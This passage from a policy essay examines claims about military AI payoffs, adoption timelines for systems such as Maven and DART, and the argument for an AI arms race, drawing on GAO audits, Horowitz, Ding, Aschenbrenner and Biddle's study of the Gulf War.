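Claims about a system's performance can be tested only if someone defines what the system is supposed to do and then measures it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 purchases of AI by four federal agencies, including the part of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that uses computer vision to find possible targets. Officials there told the auditors that the Pentagon had first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. They later learned that without such requirements in the contracts, they could not hold vendors accountable for the weekly deliveries the project relied on. They are now adding metrics and requirements for model performance before awarding follow-on contracts.

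This helps explain why the early accuracy figures for Maven are so hard to interpret. If a contract doesn't define accuracy, the vendor has no agreed test to pass or fail, and nobody can look up what it means to call an algorithm "80 percent accurate."

GAO also found that none of the four agencies systematically recorded lessons from its AI purchases, even from those it ended. The Department of Veterans Affairs tried software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. It retired the software in January 2023 after concluding that the improvement over existing tools did not justify the extra cost, the kind of comparison missing from most military claims. Its officials wrote down no lessons, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. The Pentagon and the other three agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting such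 lessons.

Officials who manage some of the most sophisticated systems in the sample told the auditors that the quality of the vendor's service affects results more than the quality of the algorithm. If they are right, performance gains credited to AI may come mostly from good engineers who visit units often.

A high price can also keep claims from winning funding. For the targeting software on the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle, vendors proposed license fees of about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army rejected these terms and is looking for cheaper ones. To justify the fees, any claimed gain in targeting would have had to be worth that much every year, on top of the price of the vehicles.

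Meanwhile, the Pentagon has fewer people to test these claims. In May 2025, nine months before the Iran war, Hegseth cut its operational test office from 94 staff to 46 and ended the office's contractor support. He said the office did redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services run their own tests, so some overlap is likely, but they also want their own programs to survive. The $300 million is a payoff claim too, and it leaves out the cost of faults that the remaining staff will miss. The projected saving equals about 1 percent of the AI Arsenal's spending plan for fiscal 2027.

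The office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI was also short of staff. It had filled three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026, according to a GAO finding reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that after the Pentagon renamed its main AI office the Super Intelligence Office this fall, outside experts urged it to publish the kind of information its predecessor had published.

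### The case for bold claims

Defenders of bold claims argue that without an exaggerated pitch there is often no program at all. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, and that by then the government is no longer buying innovation. Army officials said that the usual cycle of five years of development followed by maintenance does not suit AI. Lackey points out that the new defense technology companies receive less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's contract money. An official who presents such a system with every caveat may lose to an established program that already has a budget, a factory and a supporter in Congress.

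Strategic Computing offers the best evidence for this view. Cooper's bold version won the funding that Kahn's careful one did not. The new money roughly tripled DARPA's annual budget for image understanding, from $2–3 million to $8–9 million. Some of it went to Carnegie Mellon for a smaller robot vehicle called NavLab, and the first two cost $1.2 million. A graduate student there, Dean Pomerleau, taught a neural network to steer, and in 1995 a later vehicle drove 98 percent of the way from Washington to San Diego by itself. Much of today's work on self-driving cars descends from that research. Anyone assessing the Autonomous Land Vehicle in 1988 would have called it a failure and missed its most valuable result.

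NavLab succeeded partly because its team was not bound by bold promises. With no annual demonstration to prepare for, the team could work on methods that were accurate but slow, expecting faster computers to arrive. Martin Marietta could not, because its vehicle had to reach a set speed by a set date. A bold promise may be needed to get funding, but researchers who have to treat it as a schedule may do worse work. The cuts Schwartz made show that a field's missed targets can also hurt other researchers who seek funding later.

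The defense also applies only to promises. When an official tells Congress that a tool could cut planning from hours to minutes, legislators know the prediction may be wrong. If the official reports the same figure as a result when nobody has measured it, legislators cannot weigh the risk that the tool will fall short, and the program office loses its best reason to test it.

Programs can also move quickly without skipping the test. Maven's managers told GAO they had learned to give several vendors small contracts and try their software before making larger purchases, while still delivering new versions in 90-day cycles. Adding a comparison to each cycle would cause some delay, but much less than the two years that officials complain about.

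## What the record implies for forecasts of military adoption

Buying software doesn't ensure that an armed force will use it. Analysts who forecast military adoption often start from a payoff claim, such as the 13,000 targets struck in Iran or the 20 soldiers who matched 2,000, and reason that no armed force will pass up a gain that large. That reasoning can be checked against earlier systems, because we know roughly how long each took to go from good first results to everyday use.

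### Invention, first use, adoption and spread

Invention ends when a system works in a laboratory or a trial. First combat use comes when someone relies on it in a real operation, which for planning software can happen at a headquarters far from the fighting. Adoption means that an armed force uses the system regularly, with trained people, a budget and someone to fix it. Spread is adoption by other armed forces.

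People often report one stage as if it were another. In its 1997 review of its own successes, DARPA wrote that the "ultimate transition" of a technology comes when it is used in fielded hardware that performs well for the people who fight. Yet the review's list of technologies passed to the Air Force includes the Pilot's Associate, 1980s cockpit software that did well in simulators but never became a working system for aircraft. A count of adoptions based on that list would therefore include an invention that never reached working use in aircraft.

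An account on a new system means only that someone can log in. The work has changed when staff do a task the new way and stop doing it the old way, so one useful sign is what happens to the old system. Route Fifty's *Defense makes critical system switch to GCCS* (1996) covers the Pentagon's move of its deployment-planning databases to a new command network that summer. The 20 old mainframe computers kept running as a backup "for an indefinite period", which was prudent but also meant that the Pentagon did not yet trust the new network to do the job alone.

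### Four timelines

| | DART | Project Maven | AI air combat | Predictive maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Proposal, May 1990 | April 2017 | AlphaDogfight trials, August 2020 | Pentagon policy, 2002 |
| First operational use | Winter of 1990–91 | December 2017 | None publicly known | Scattered, on some aircraft and vehicles |
| Adoption | Several commands by 1992, but not yet part of the main planning system | All US combatant commands by September 2026 | Test flights only, from December 2022 | Limited progress by December 2022 |

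DART, the logistics scheduler, moved quickly from proposal to installation. DARPA held a workshop on planning software in December 1989 and had a written proposal by May 1990. BBN, one of the developers, dates the first demonstrations to July 25 and August 3, and the first installation at Transportation Command to the week of August 13, less than two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait. This was an early version of the tool that planners used that winter. Berliner and colleagues write that Transportation Command and other headquarters later used DART extensively in planning conferences, exercises and crises.

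Most deployment planning, however, ran on the Joint Operation Planning and Execution System (JOPES), which linked all the headquarters involved. In December 1992, Berliner and colleagues wrote only that DART's functions were "eventually expected" to become part of JOPES. JOPES ran on the Pentagon's old mainframe network. That same month, the Pentagon stopped paying to modernize that network and put the money into a replacement, the Global Command and Control System, so JOPES was about to move.

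*Evolutionary Acquisition of the Global Command and Control System* (Wallis, Graham and White, 1998), a study done for the Pentagon, drew on interviews with 55 people involved in the move to that system. It found that the gains planners had been promised for JOPES "have not occurred". The heaviest users of JOPES, including Transportation Command, complained that it was slow and that its databases did not match one another. Hundreds of software problems remained open, and a significant number were classed as preventing programs from doing their job. The study mentions DART only once, and its glossary gets the name wrong. But it gives DART as an example of the experimental tools that commanders asked for and often got through a fast track, so some form of DART may have reached the new network.

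A year later JOPES was still the working tool. Mulvehill and Caroli wrote in *JADE* (1999) that building a deployment database took days or weeks and that users complained about the speed. Their program, also called JADE, was meant to cut the time to about an hour by reusing pieces of old plans. They had shown it to 15 organizations, but it was still a prototype. Mulvehill worked for BBN and Caroli for the Air Force laboratory that sponsored the work, so both had a reason to stress how slow the existing tool was. Building a database is also a bigger job than the analysis DART sped up, so their account doesn't show that DART's gain had vanished. But the mainstream process was still slow nine years after DART's famous success. The set of planning tools that JADE had been designed to join didn't appear in a regular release of the command system until about 2003.

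Project Maven also reached users quickly, with its first algorithm in the Middle East eight months after the project began. In October 2022, the Pentagon's transfer of parts of the project to its new AI office was delayed for a reason unrelated to Maven's performance. Margaret Palmieri, the office's deputy chief, told a conference that a stopgap budget was "the one thing" holding up the move. Congress had extended the old budget until mid-December, which kept spending level and, as Demarest reports, left no money for changes like this one. The order to make the Maven Smart System a program of record came in March 2026, more than eight years after the first algorithm went to the Middle East.

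The Pentagon started with an image detector called Maven and ended up adopting a whole command platform under the same name. A forecaster who predicted in 2017 that Maven would be everywhere within ten years would have been largely wrong about what the product would be, even with the name right.

AI air combat has the most dramatic demonstration of the four. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials, programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights. The fights were at close range with guns only. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor does reliably, and the program took head-on shots that pilots avoid in training because they risk a collision.

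AI dogfighting software moved from the simulator to a real cockpit in a little over two years, which is fast. In December 2022 AI programs flew a modified F-16 called the X-62A, with safety pilots aboard, and in September 2023 the X-62A flew AI-controlled dogfights against a crewed F-16. The Air Force's new uncrewed fighters, which are likely to be among the first aircraft to use such software in service, first flew in 2025. But more than six years after the simulator trials, no air force is publicly known to have an AI dogfighter in regular service.

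Predictive maintenance is perhaps the most instructive case. Software analyzes sensor readings and repair records to estimate which parts will fail soon, so that mechanics can replace them before they strand a truck or ground a helicopter. Airlines do this routinely. Pentagon policy has called for it since 2002, but in December 2022 GAO reported that the armed services had made limited progress and had not consistently tracked the results, and it made 16 recommendations.

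The lack of tracking makes it hard to know whether slow adoption was a mistake. When mechanics replace a part early, nobody can tell whether it would have broken soon or lasted another year. To find out whether the software helps, a service would have to maintain some vehicles by its advice and similar vehicles on the ordinary schedule, then compare breakdowns and spending on parts. The clearest recent sign of growth is that in May 2025 the Air Force raised the ceiling on its agreement with C3 AI, the company that supplies its predictive maintenance tool, from $100 million to $450 million. The increase is evidence of demand for the software, but it does not show that fewer aircraft broke down.

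DART and Maven both had operational users within a year, but years later the Pentagon was still working out where each belonged. Forecasters could infer very little from that early speed about how long adoption would take.

### Why a success may not spread

Forecasters who expect rapid adoption tend to reason that once a system has worked in a trial or a war, other forces will notice, and that because those forces have the money and skill to adopt it, its use will spread fast.

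The political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory offers one way to test forecasts of military adoption. In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, he argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on its financial cost and on how much an armed force must change its training, careers and organization to use it. He calls the ability to make such changes organizational capital. Innovations that require little change spread quickly if they are cheap, and mainly among rich states if they are expensive. Cheap innovations that require a lot of change favor young or flexible organizations, which can overtake great powers. Few forces ever master innovations that are expensive and also require a lot of change. Aircraft carriers are his clearest example of this last kind. Every navy saw what carriers could do in the Pacific war, yet only a handful of countries have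 operated large ones since.

Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, which improve many kinds of work. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain more from spreading such a technology across their whole economy than from inventing it first. Spreading it takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. American factories got half of their mechanical power from electric motors only around 1920, nearly forty years after the first commercial power stations opened. Ding and Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, have argued that AI will change armed forces in the same gradual way.

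A successful trial usually shows that a system works for a selected team, often with its developers present. DART's first wartime users had its builders on call, and Heron's program had perfect information. The 18th Airborne Corps, whose exercises made Maven's reputation, had technically minded leaders and engineers on hand, which gave it unusual organizational capital, in Horowitz's terms. Its results are good evidence of what the best headquarters can do, so a forecast for an average headquarters should start lower.

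Systems also leave trials before they are ready. The Pentagon's fast route for prototypes is meant to take no more than five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies, and that some programs on it ended with nothing troops could use. The most expensive weapon programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. DARPA's review put that time at a few years in the 1940s and more than a decade in the 1970s, so it has not improved in half a century. Software should be much faster to deliver than these submarines, missiles and aircraft, but the figures are still a reason for caution when forecasting how soon a system that worked in trials will reach troops.

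Horowitz calls the moment when an innovation's value becomes plain to outsiders its demonstration point. The Iran war looks like Maven's, but the evidence it gave was ambiguous. Foreign military staffs saw a very high count of targets struck but no published error rates, and the war then dragged on with American aims unmet. One staff could reasonably conclude that it needs such a platform at once, and another that the platform made little difference.

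States also don't have to copy an innovation they have seen work. Horowitz points out that they can look for a counter, rely on an ally who has the innovation, or stay out of the competition. Faced with Maven, Iran used buried missile sites, scattered mobile launchers and attacks on tankers rather than a similar system of its own. A small NATO member may decide that the alliance's copy of Maven is enough.

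An army with few drones and no satellites can make less use of a platform that merges data, even though the software is cheap compared with an aircraft carrier. Such an army has less data to put on the shared map and fewer weapons to fire at the targets it finds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a conference in September that allies often "don't have the resources … the experience … the scale that we do", according to Defense One.

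Organizational change is harder to bring about. Stanley said that the most successful organizations had changed how they operate, and that automating an existing process achieved less. Commanders used to wait hours for a new satellite image. They now get one in minutes with possible targets already marked, but the time saved is lost if the next meeting is still at six in the evening.

Wallis and colleagues had found much the same in 1998. They blamed the disappointment with JOPES mainly on the planning process beneath it. Planners had to build deployments from generic units that rarely existed, and moving the process to newer computers did not change that. Training had also lagged behind the software by many months. Berliner and colleagues had predicted a similar problem for DART, writing that the main limit on analyzing plans was now the planner's ability to use the new tools.

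Ding's theory gives a reason to expect this to last. A few experts can build a good targeting tool, but every headquarters that uses it needs people who keep its data clean and notice when the model is wrong. Armed forces also move people to new posts every two or three years, so they have to keep repeating the training.

Military AI may spread slowly even if each step in the argument for fast adoption is likely to hold. If a forecaster gives each of the three steps an 80 percent chance and the steps are independent, the chance that all three hold is only about 51 percent. Even a force that has seen a good system and can absorb it still has to pay for it, approve it and retire what it replaces. Stanley said that the path from the Pentagon's first public call for proposals to permission to run the software on its networks could take 18 months.

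### The evidence for speed

The strongest evidence for fast adoption comes from 2026. Harper reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said about 50,000 people used Maven in January and over 100,000 did by September 22, and that the Pentagon was extending it to the National Guard Bureau.

The number of users grew from more than 20,000 in May 2025 to 50,000 eight months later, doubling about every six months, as Palantir claims. At that rate there would have been about 130,000 users by late September. If "over 100,000" means only slightly over, growth slowed a little, even though a war gave people strong reason to sign up. The figures are round, so the slowdown is uncertain, but they don't support a forecast of accelerating growth.

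Mazol did not say how often these people use the platform or what they stopped doing once they had it. The Pentagon employs about three million people, so 100,000 users are roughly 3 percent of its workforce. That could be nearly everyone who needs the platform for targeting and intelligence, or a small part of those who could use it for supplies and budgets, as the Pentagon now intends.

Chatbots have spread far faster. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its main portal for commercial AI tools, in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. About two months later it reported more than a million users, around a third of the department. It has since added tools from OpenAI and xAI.

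Horowitz's theory fits this contrast well. A chatbot costs little for each extra user and requires no change in procedure when, for example, a sergeant uses it to draft a memo. Maven requires intelligence, operations and legal staff to work from the same screen. Similarly, in the 1990s the commands most liked the parts of their new command network that resembled the commercial Internet, such as e-mail, web pages and chat groups, while its specialized planning software disappointed the heaviest users. The network itself was fielded quickly, reaching more than 500 sites within four years of its conception.

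A technology can also spread largely through the civilian economy. DARPA paid for packet switching, the method the Internet uses to move data, and military networks adopted it in the 1970s. Commercial firms then made it standard, and the Pentagon now buys ordinary routers. DARPA concluded that the best way to get a technology into the Defense Department is often to pass it to industry first. Language models have also reached the military through industry, and many soldiers already know how to use them when they join.

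A million users is weak evidence of a military payoff, since some will have logged in only once, out of curiosity or on orders. The number is good evidence that access is no longer the obstacle, but forecasters should look elsewhere for evidence that staffs work differently.

### Does the older record still apply?

A strong objection is that today's models are far more capable than anything in the older record. DART could check a plan that people had written, while a current model can draft the plan, explain it in plain English, and write the code that connects two incompatible databases. If the earlier systems spread slowly because they were not good enough, their history is weak evidence about how fast current models will spread.

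To judge whether better models will speed military adoption, forecasters can ask which past delays such models would have shortened. Maven's first years would have gone much faster, because its early algorithms failed in snow and in unfamiliar terrain. Software that takes questions in plain English would have made it easier to train DART's users, and AI that writes code might have connected DART to JOPES in weeks. Predictive maintenance would have benefited from a model that could read messy repair logs.

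Other delays had nothing to do with the quality of the AI. The Pentagon abandoned the network that JOPES ran on. A stopgap budget froze Maven's transfer. The services did not track the results of predictive maintenance because nobody required them to. In air combat, the software beat a skilled pilot in 2020, and much of the time since has gone into sensors, aircraft and showing that it can fly safely.

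The bottleneck formula applies to adoption as well as to strikes. Suppose a system takes nine years to adopt, and half of that time is spent on technical problems that better models could solve instantly. Adoption would then take four and a half years. That improvement is big enough to include in any forecast, but it is a twofold speedup, well short of tenfold. To go much faster, the Pentagon would also have to shorten budgeting, approval and training. It is trying AI tools on some of this work, including the security approvals that Stanley called a bottleneck. If those pilots succeed, adoption will be faster than forecasts based on the older record predict.

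Better models should reach forces that already have a platform quickly and new users slowly. Once a headquarters runs Maven, a new model can replace an old one without a new contract, new training or new procedures. The Pentagon replaced Claude on the platform within months.

War also affects how quickly militaries adopt AI, so forecasters should state whether they assume peace. The Gulf crisis moved DART from the laboratory into use within months, and Maven's user count doubled in a year that included a major campaign.

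### A worked forecast

Suppose a medium-sized NATO army with 200 people in targeting staffs is about to buy a platform like Maven. A salesman cites the American officer who could sign off on 80 targets an hour, up from 30. That is 62.5 percent less time per target, so the same work would need 125 fewer people. How much of that saving should the army expect by the end of 2031?

The first thing to estimate is the chance that most of its targeting staffs will use the platform routinely by then. In the four timelines, Maven, AI air combat and predictive maintenance did not reach routine use across their intended units within five years of a first operational use or successful trial, and DART is a borderline case. That makes zero or one success in four, depending on how DART is counted. With so few cases, a standard correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives one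 in six or two in six. A rough starting estimate of one in four, or odds of 1 to 3, lies between them.

The forecaster then adjusts the odds for what is different this time. If a piece of evidence is three times as likely to turn up before a success as before a failure, it triples the odds of success. The multipliers here are judgments, and another forecaster could defend different ones.

- The platform is a finished product in wide American use, unlike the four systems at their start. Multiply by 3.
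- The army has fewer engineers and less data than the Americans. Multiply by 1/2.
- Current models are better, and its staff already use chatbots. Multiply by 2.

The odds go from 1 to 3 to even, a 50 percent chance.

Forecasts should also discount the size of the gain, because the officer's 80 an hour was a peak. If he normally manages 55, he saves about 45 percent of the sign-off time. Signing off is only one part of the work on a target, and any savings in the other parts need their own evidence. Some headquarters will have the software without changing how they work.

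| | Middle estimate | Everything goes well |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved in signing off | 45% | 62.5% |
| Signing off as a share of the whole job | 20% | 50% |
| Staffs that change how they work | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of routine use by 2031 | 50% | 90% |
| Expected saving across the army | About 2% | About 25% |
| Equivalent in staff, out of 200 | 4 or 5 | About 50 |

The expected saving is the product of the four rows above it. Even in the favorable column, it is less than half of the 125 people in the sales pitch, and the calculation does not assume that the officer's estimate was wrong.

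The middle estimate averages very different outcomes. There is an even chance that the platform never becomes routine and saves almost nothing. If it does become routine, it saves between 4 and 5 percent. The four numbers are also linked, because an army with good leaders is more likely both to adopt the platform and to change its habits. Very small and fairly large savings are therefore both more likely than they would be if the numbers were independent.

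The army may still be right to buy the platform. It may want to share data with allies or find targets it would otherwise miss, and a count of staff hours includes neither benefit. But it should not cut 125 posts in advance. Before signing, it could time staff work at ten of its headquarters for a month, with and without the platform. That would cost little and replace the two guesses in the top half of the table with measurements.

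## The argument from military payoffs to an AI race

Payoff claims also feed a larger argument about rival powers. If AI wins battles, the reasoning goes, no great power can let another get far ahead, so each has to move fast even if it tests less. The argument has four steps:

1. AI gives armed forces large gains on the battlefield.
2. The gains go mainly to whoever leads, and they last.
3. A rival is close.
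4. So moving fast matters more than testing or restraint.

The last step depends on the other three. If the gains are small or easy to copy, falling behind does little harm, and if no rival is close, there is time to test.

### Two versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this argument at length in "The Free World Must Prevail," an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He is writing about superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human experts, not the software armies use now. He expects it to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade.

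He uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the value of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, stealth, sensors and tank sights, and argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

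A lead of a few years equals a few decades of normal progress under his forecast of speed. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years at that normal pace. If AI only tripled the pace, the same lead would equal six to nine years, far less than the coalition had over Iraq.

The Pentagon applies the argument to the AI available today. In a January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means making an AI system do what the people responsible for it intend, though Hegseth did not define the word. He wanted new commercial models available to the military within 30 days of their public release. He also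 set up a board that can waive any requirement not written into law, and told budget staff to review the funding of exercises that make no real use of AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

Chinese leaders also want to move faster. President Xi Jinping called in July for wider military use of AI and autonomous systems, according to the Ukrainian news report *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Syzov, 2026).

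Aschenbrenner and Hegseth disagree about how to use a lead. Aschenbrenner wants one partly so that the United States can slow down, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment to make sure its AI is safe. A country two years ahead could pause for six months and still be 18 months ahead, while a country two months ahead would end up four months behind. Hegseth writes that the United States already leads and has combat data "that no other military can replicate". By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, a lead like that is a reason to test more. Hegseth wants to hurry to protect it, but he does not name the rival or estimate how close it is.

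### What won the Gulf War

The Iran war is weak evidence for large gains from AI, because finding new targets can have raised the number struck by at most a factor of about 1.4. The Gulf War looks like much stronger evidence, because few modern victories were as one-sided. American generals promoted it at the time as a "paradigmatic event" that revealed the future of war, in the words of The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War*. Their confidence in air power survived the messier wars of the 1990s. Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* notes that large Bosnian and Kosovar ground forces were fighting during the air campaigns there, yet Americans still concluded that they could achieve their goals largely from the air.

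The political scientist Stephen Biddle challenged the usual account of the Gulf War in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), which set out to explain why fewer than one in 3,000 coalition soldiers died. That death rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in its 1967 victory, and even the best published forecast before the war was too high by a factor of three.

Technology alone does not explain losses that low. The US Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army, even though they attacked in 1960s-era tanks without the thermal sights that let Army crews see through dust and darkness. At the Army's training center in the Mojave Desert, units with the best American tanks almost always lost to a practice enemy with simulated Soviet-type tanks. A gap in skill does not explain the losses either, since Israel in 1967 and Britain against Italy in 1941 had comparable advantages and lost soldiers at ten times the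 rate or more.

Biddle argues that new weapons made the enemy's mistakes far more damaging. His main example is a battle on February 26, 1991, near a map line called 73 Easting. Iraq's Republican Guard had piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles stood out on the flat desert, and American crews watched their shells go through the sand, through the tank and out the other side. The Iraqi outposts sent no warning, and many Iraqi crews probably took the first explosions for an air raid and ran to their shelters. In about 40 minutes, nine American tanks and 12 lighter armored vehicles destroyed 69 Iraqi armored vehicles.

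The Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center where Biddle worked, then simulated the battle on a computer, changing a few conditions at a time. The American force had 68 armored vehicles.

| Simulated version of the battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but stay behind sand piles | About 2 |
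| Iraqis dig in and get a warning | Almost 50 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes, but Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes, but Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| Both Iraqi mistakes, but Americans arrive strung out | More than 25 |

The Americans lose 38 more vehicles if they don't have thermal sights and control of the air, or almost 48 more if instead the Iraqis avoid their two mistakes. Each factor seems to account for nearly the whole result, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the victory was due to technology. Aschenbrenner is right that the coalition could not have won with so few losses without its technological lead, but a similar lead would have helped much less against a competent army.

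Biddle concluded that technology acts as a "wedge" that widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but makes little difference between equally skilled ones. If that is true of AI, a lead would give the United States an overwhelming advantage over an army like Iraq's, but a much smaller one over the kind of rival people imagine in an AI race. Biddle also warned against cutting training to pay for faster modernization.

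Biddle's critics replied in 1997, and he answered them that year in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*. Daryl Press argued that either technology or skill alone was enough to win. Marines with older equipment had beaten off an Iraqi attack at Burqan without loss, and the Army's M1A1 tank had proved nearly invulnerable at Wadi al-Batin. Biddle answered that the Marines were defending, which is easier than attacking, and that Wadi al-Batin did not test the M1A1 against a skilled enemy. At least 76 Iraqi tanks there scored only four to 11 hits at point-blank range, yet the Iraqis still knocked out four M1A1s.

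Biddle has the stronger argument here, because bad gunners reveal little about what good ones could do. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that he relied too much on one short battle. That is a fair complaint about the numbers in the table, which come from a model of a fight in open desert. The version with almost 50 losses assumes that the Iraqis performed like Americans in every other way too. Mahnken and Watts credited the victory to "situation awareness", or knowing better than the enemy what is going on. Their theory is the most favorable to AI, since a platform like Maven provides a shared picture of the battlefield. Press's theory only partly supports the race argument. If technology alone can win, a lead is worth having, but a well-trained army can manage without one if skill alone can also win.

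AI could also narrow the gap that Biddle says technology widens between skilled and unskilled armies, by supplying the skill. Software that warned of an attack and pointed out badly dug positions would have corrected the two Iraqi mistakes in the simulation. Such tools would help the least skilled armies most and shrink the leader's advantage.

Biddle studied late twentieth-century weapons, so his findings can't settle what superintelligence would do. An Iraqi crew could have hidden from a thermal sight by digging in. Aschenbrenner expects sensors that can find even the quietest nuclear submarines, and evidence from the 1991 Gulf War can't confirm or rule that out.

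### How long a lead lasts

A lead justifies hurrying only if rivals can neither copy it nor counter it cheaply. Aschenbrenner's other example of superior technology is Israel and its allies intercepting "99%" of 300 missiles in an Iranian attack. That percentage leaves out the cost of the interceptors. In the 2026 war, Iran used cheap drones to draw out much more expensive interceptors. This tactic can leave a defender short of interceptors a month after it stopped nearly everything on the first night. Chinese military researchers have taken a close interest in it, according to Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026).

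The United States has itself copied a weapon from a weaker country. LUCAS, one of its new attack drones, is a reverse-engineered version of Iran's Shahed-136. According to Ma (2026), in the Hong Kong commentary *告別冷戰軍事神話* ("Farewell to the Cold War Military Myth"), a LUCAS costs about $35,000 and a Tomahawk missile costs more than $2.4 million, or nearly 70 times as much.

The United States also shares some of its AI advantage with its partners. The Washington Institute notes reports that Central Command used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia develop targets in Yemen, and that the command announced a joint military AI task force with the United Arab Emirates. Sharing with partners does not give a rival the same gains, although each partner is another target for the rival's spies.

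Kane and Chaudhry argue that competition depends on how broadly a military integrates a capability, not on who fields the most advanced system first. This fits the adoption theories of Michael Horowitz and Jeffrey Ding. It also weakens the case for a sprint, since broad use requires training and maintenance, which monthly model releases do not provide.

A lead in design also takes time to become a lead in equipment. If a force replaces its equipment evenly over *T* years and its designs are *L* years ahead, only *L*/*T* of its equipment is beyond what the rival can make. With a two-year lead and a ten-year replacement cycle, a fifth of the equipment is. The coalition's lead in 1991 was 20 to 30 years, more than enough time to replace all the equipment on a ten-year cycle.

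Aschenbrenner replies that AI would also speed up production, through robot factories that multiply rapidly. If these factories could re-equip a whole force in a year, a two-year lead would leave enough time to do it. Software needs no factory, and he suggests that superhuman hacking might be enough to shut down a rival's forces. His argument is therefore strongest for cyberattacks, where a country could fully exploit a lead of months, and weaker for anything that must be built in large numbers and that soldiers must learn to use.

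### How close the rival is

The missile gap is the standard example of overstating a rival's strength. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. That December, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, spoke of 3,000. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the gap in 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

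American spy planes had found little sign of such a force, but President Eisenhower kept their pictures secret. The first successful spy satellites followed in 1960. By September 1961 the official estimate of Soviet missile launchers was between 10 and 25, and historians usually put the true number at about four. The United States already had several dozen.

Although the missile gap did not exist, the Kennedy administration went on to plan a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union passed the American total around 1970. The false estimate was only one cause of this buildup. The Air Force wanted the missiles anyway, and the Soviets had their own reasons, including their humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis.

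The United States has also underestimated its rivals. In 1949 American intelligence thought the first Soviet atomic bomb would most likely come in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. In the 1970s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed that, after the missile gap, American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers were mostly too low for the rest of the 1960s. But Japan's Fifth Generation computer project frightened Washington in the 1980s and then produced little. We cannot tell from these past errors whether the current estimate of China is too high or too low.

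Analysts in 1961 could count launch pads in a photograph, but satellite images can't show how well a headquarters uses its software. China's military AI programs are secret, and experts told Euronews' *'AI is the key to global power status'* (2026) that their true extent is unclear despite public displays of autonomous drones and robot dogs. Some Chinese publicity is as hard to evaluate as Khrushchev's boast that the Soviet Union was producing missiles like sausages. The South China Morning Post ran a headline saying that a new battlefield AI in a Chinese command tent "outsmarts everyone".

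Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could compete with the United States by building power stations and data centers faster and by stealing American algorithms. He wrote that in the previous decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the entire United States had. China's best models were then level with those of America's second-tier labs, and they have improved a great deal since, which supports his view. But he was comparing countries' AI industries, and a strong industry doesn't ensure that the military uses AI well, as the Pentagon's slow adoption shows. How well China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use AI is therefore a separate question. Syzov reports that at least seven university laboratories that work with the PLA have tried to get advanced chips from the American company Nvidia, which suggests both ambition and dependence on American hardware.

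Biddle's work suggests looking at skill as well. The PLA has not fought a major war in nearly five decades. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman 2026), named after a Chinese phrase for an army gone soft without combat, devotes a chapter to exploiting the PLA's weaknesses.

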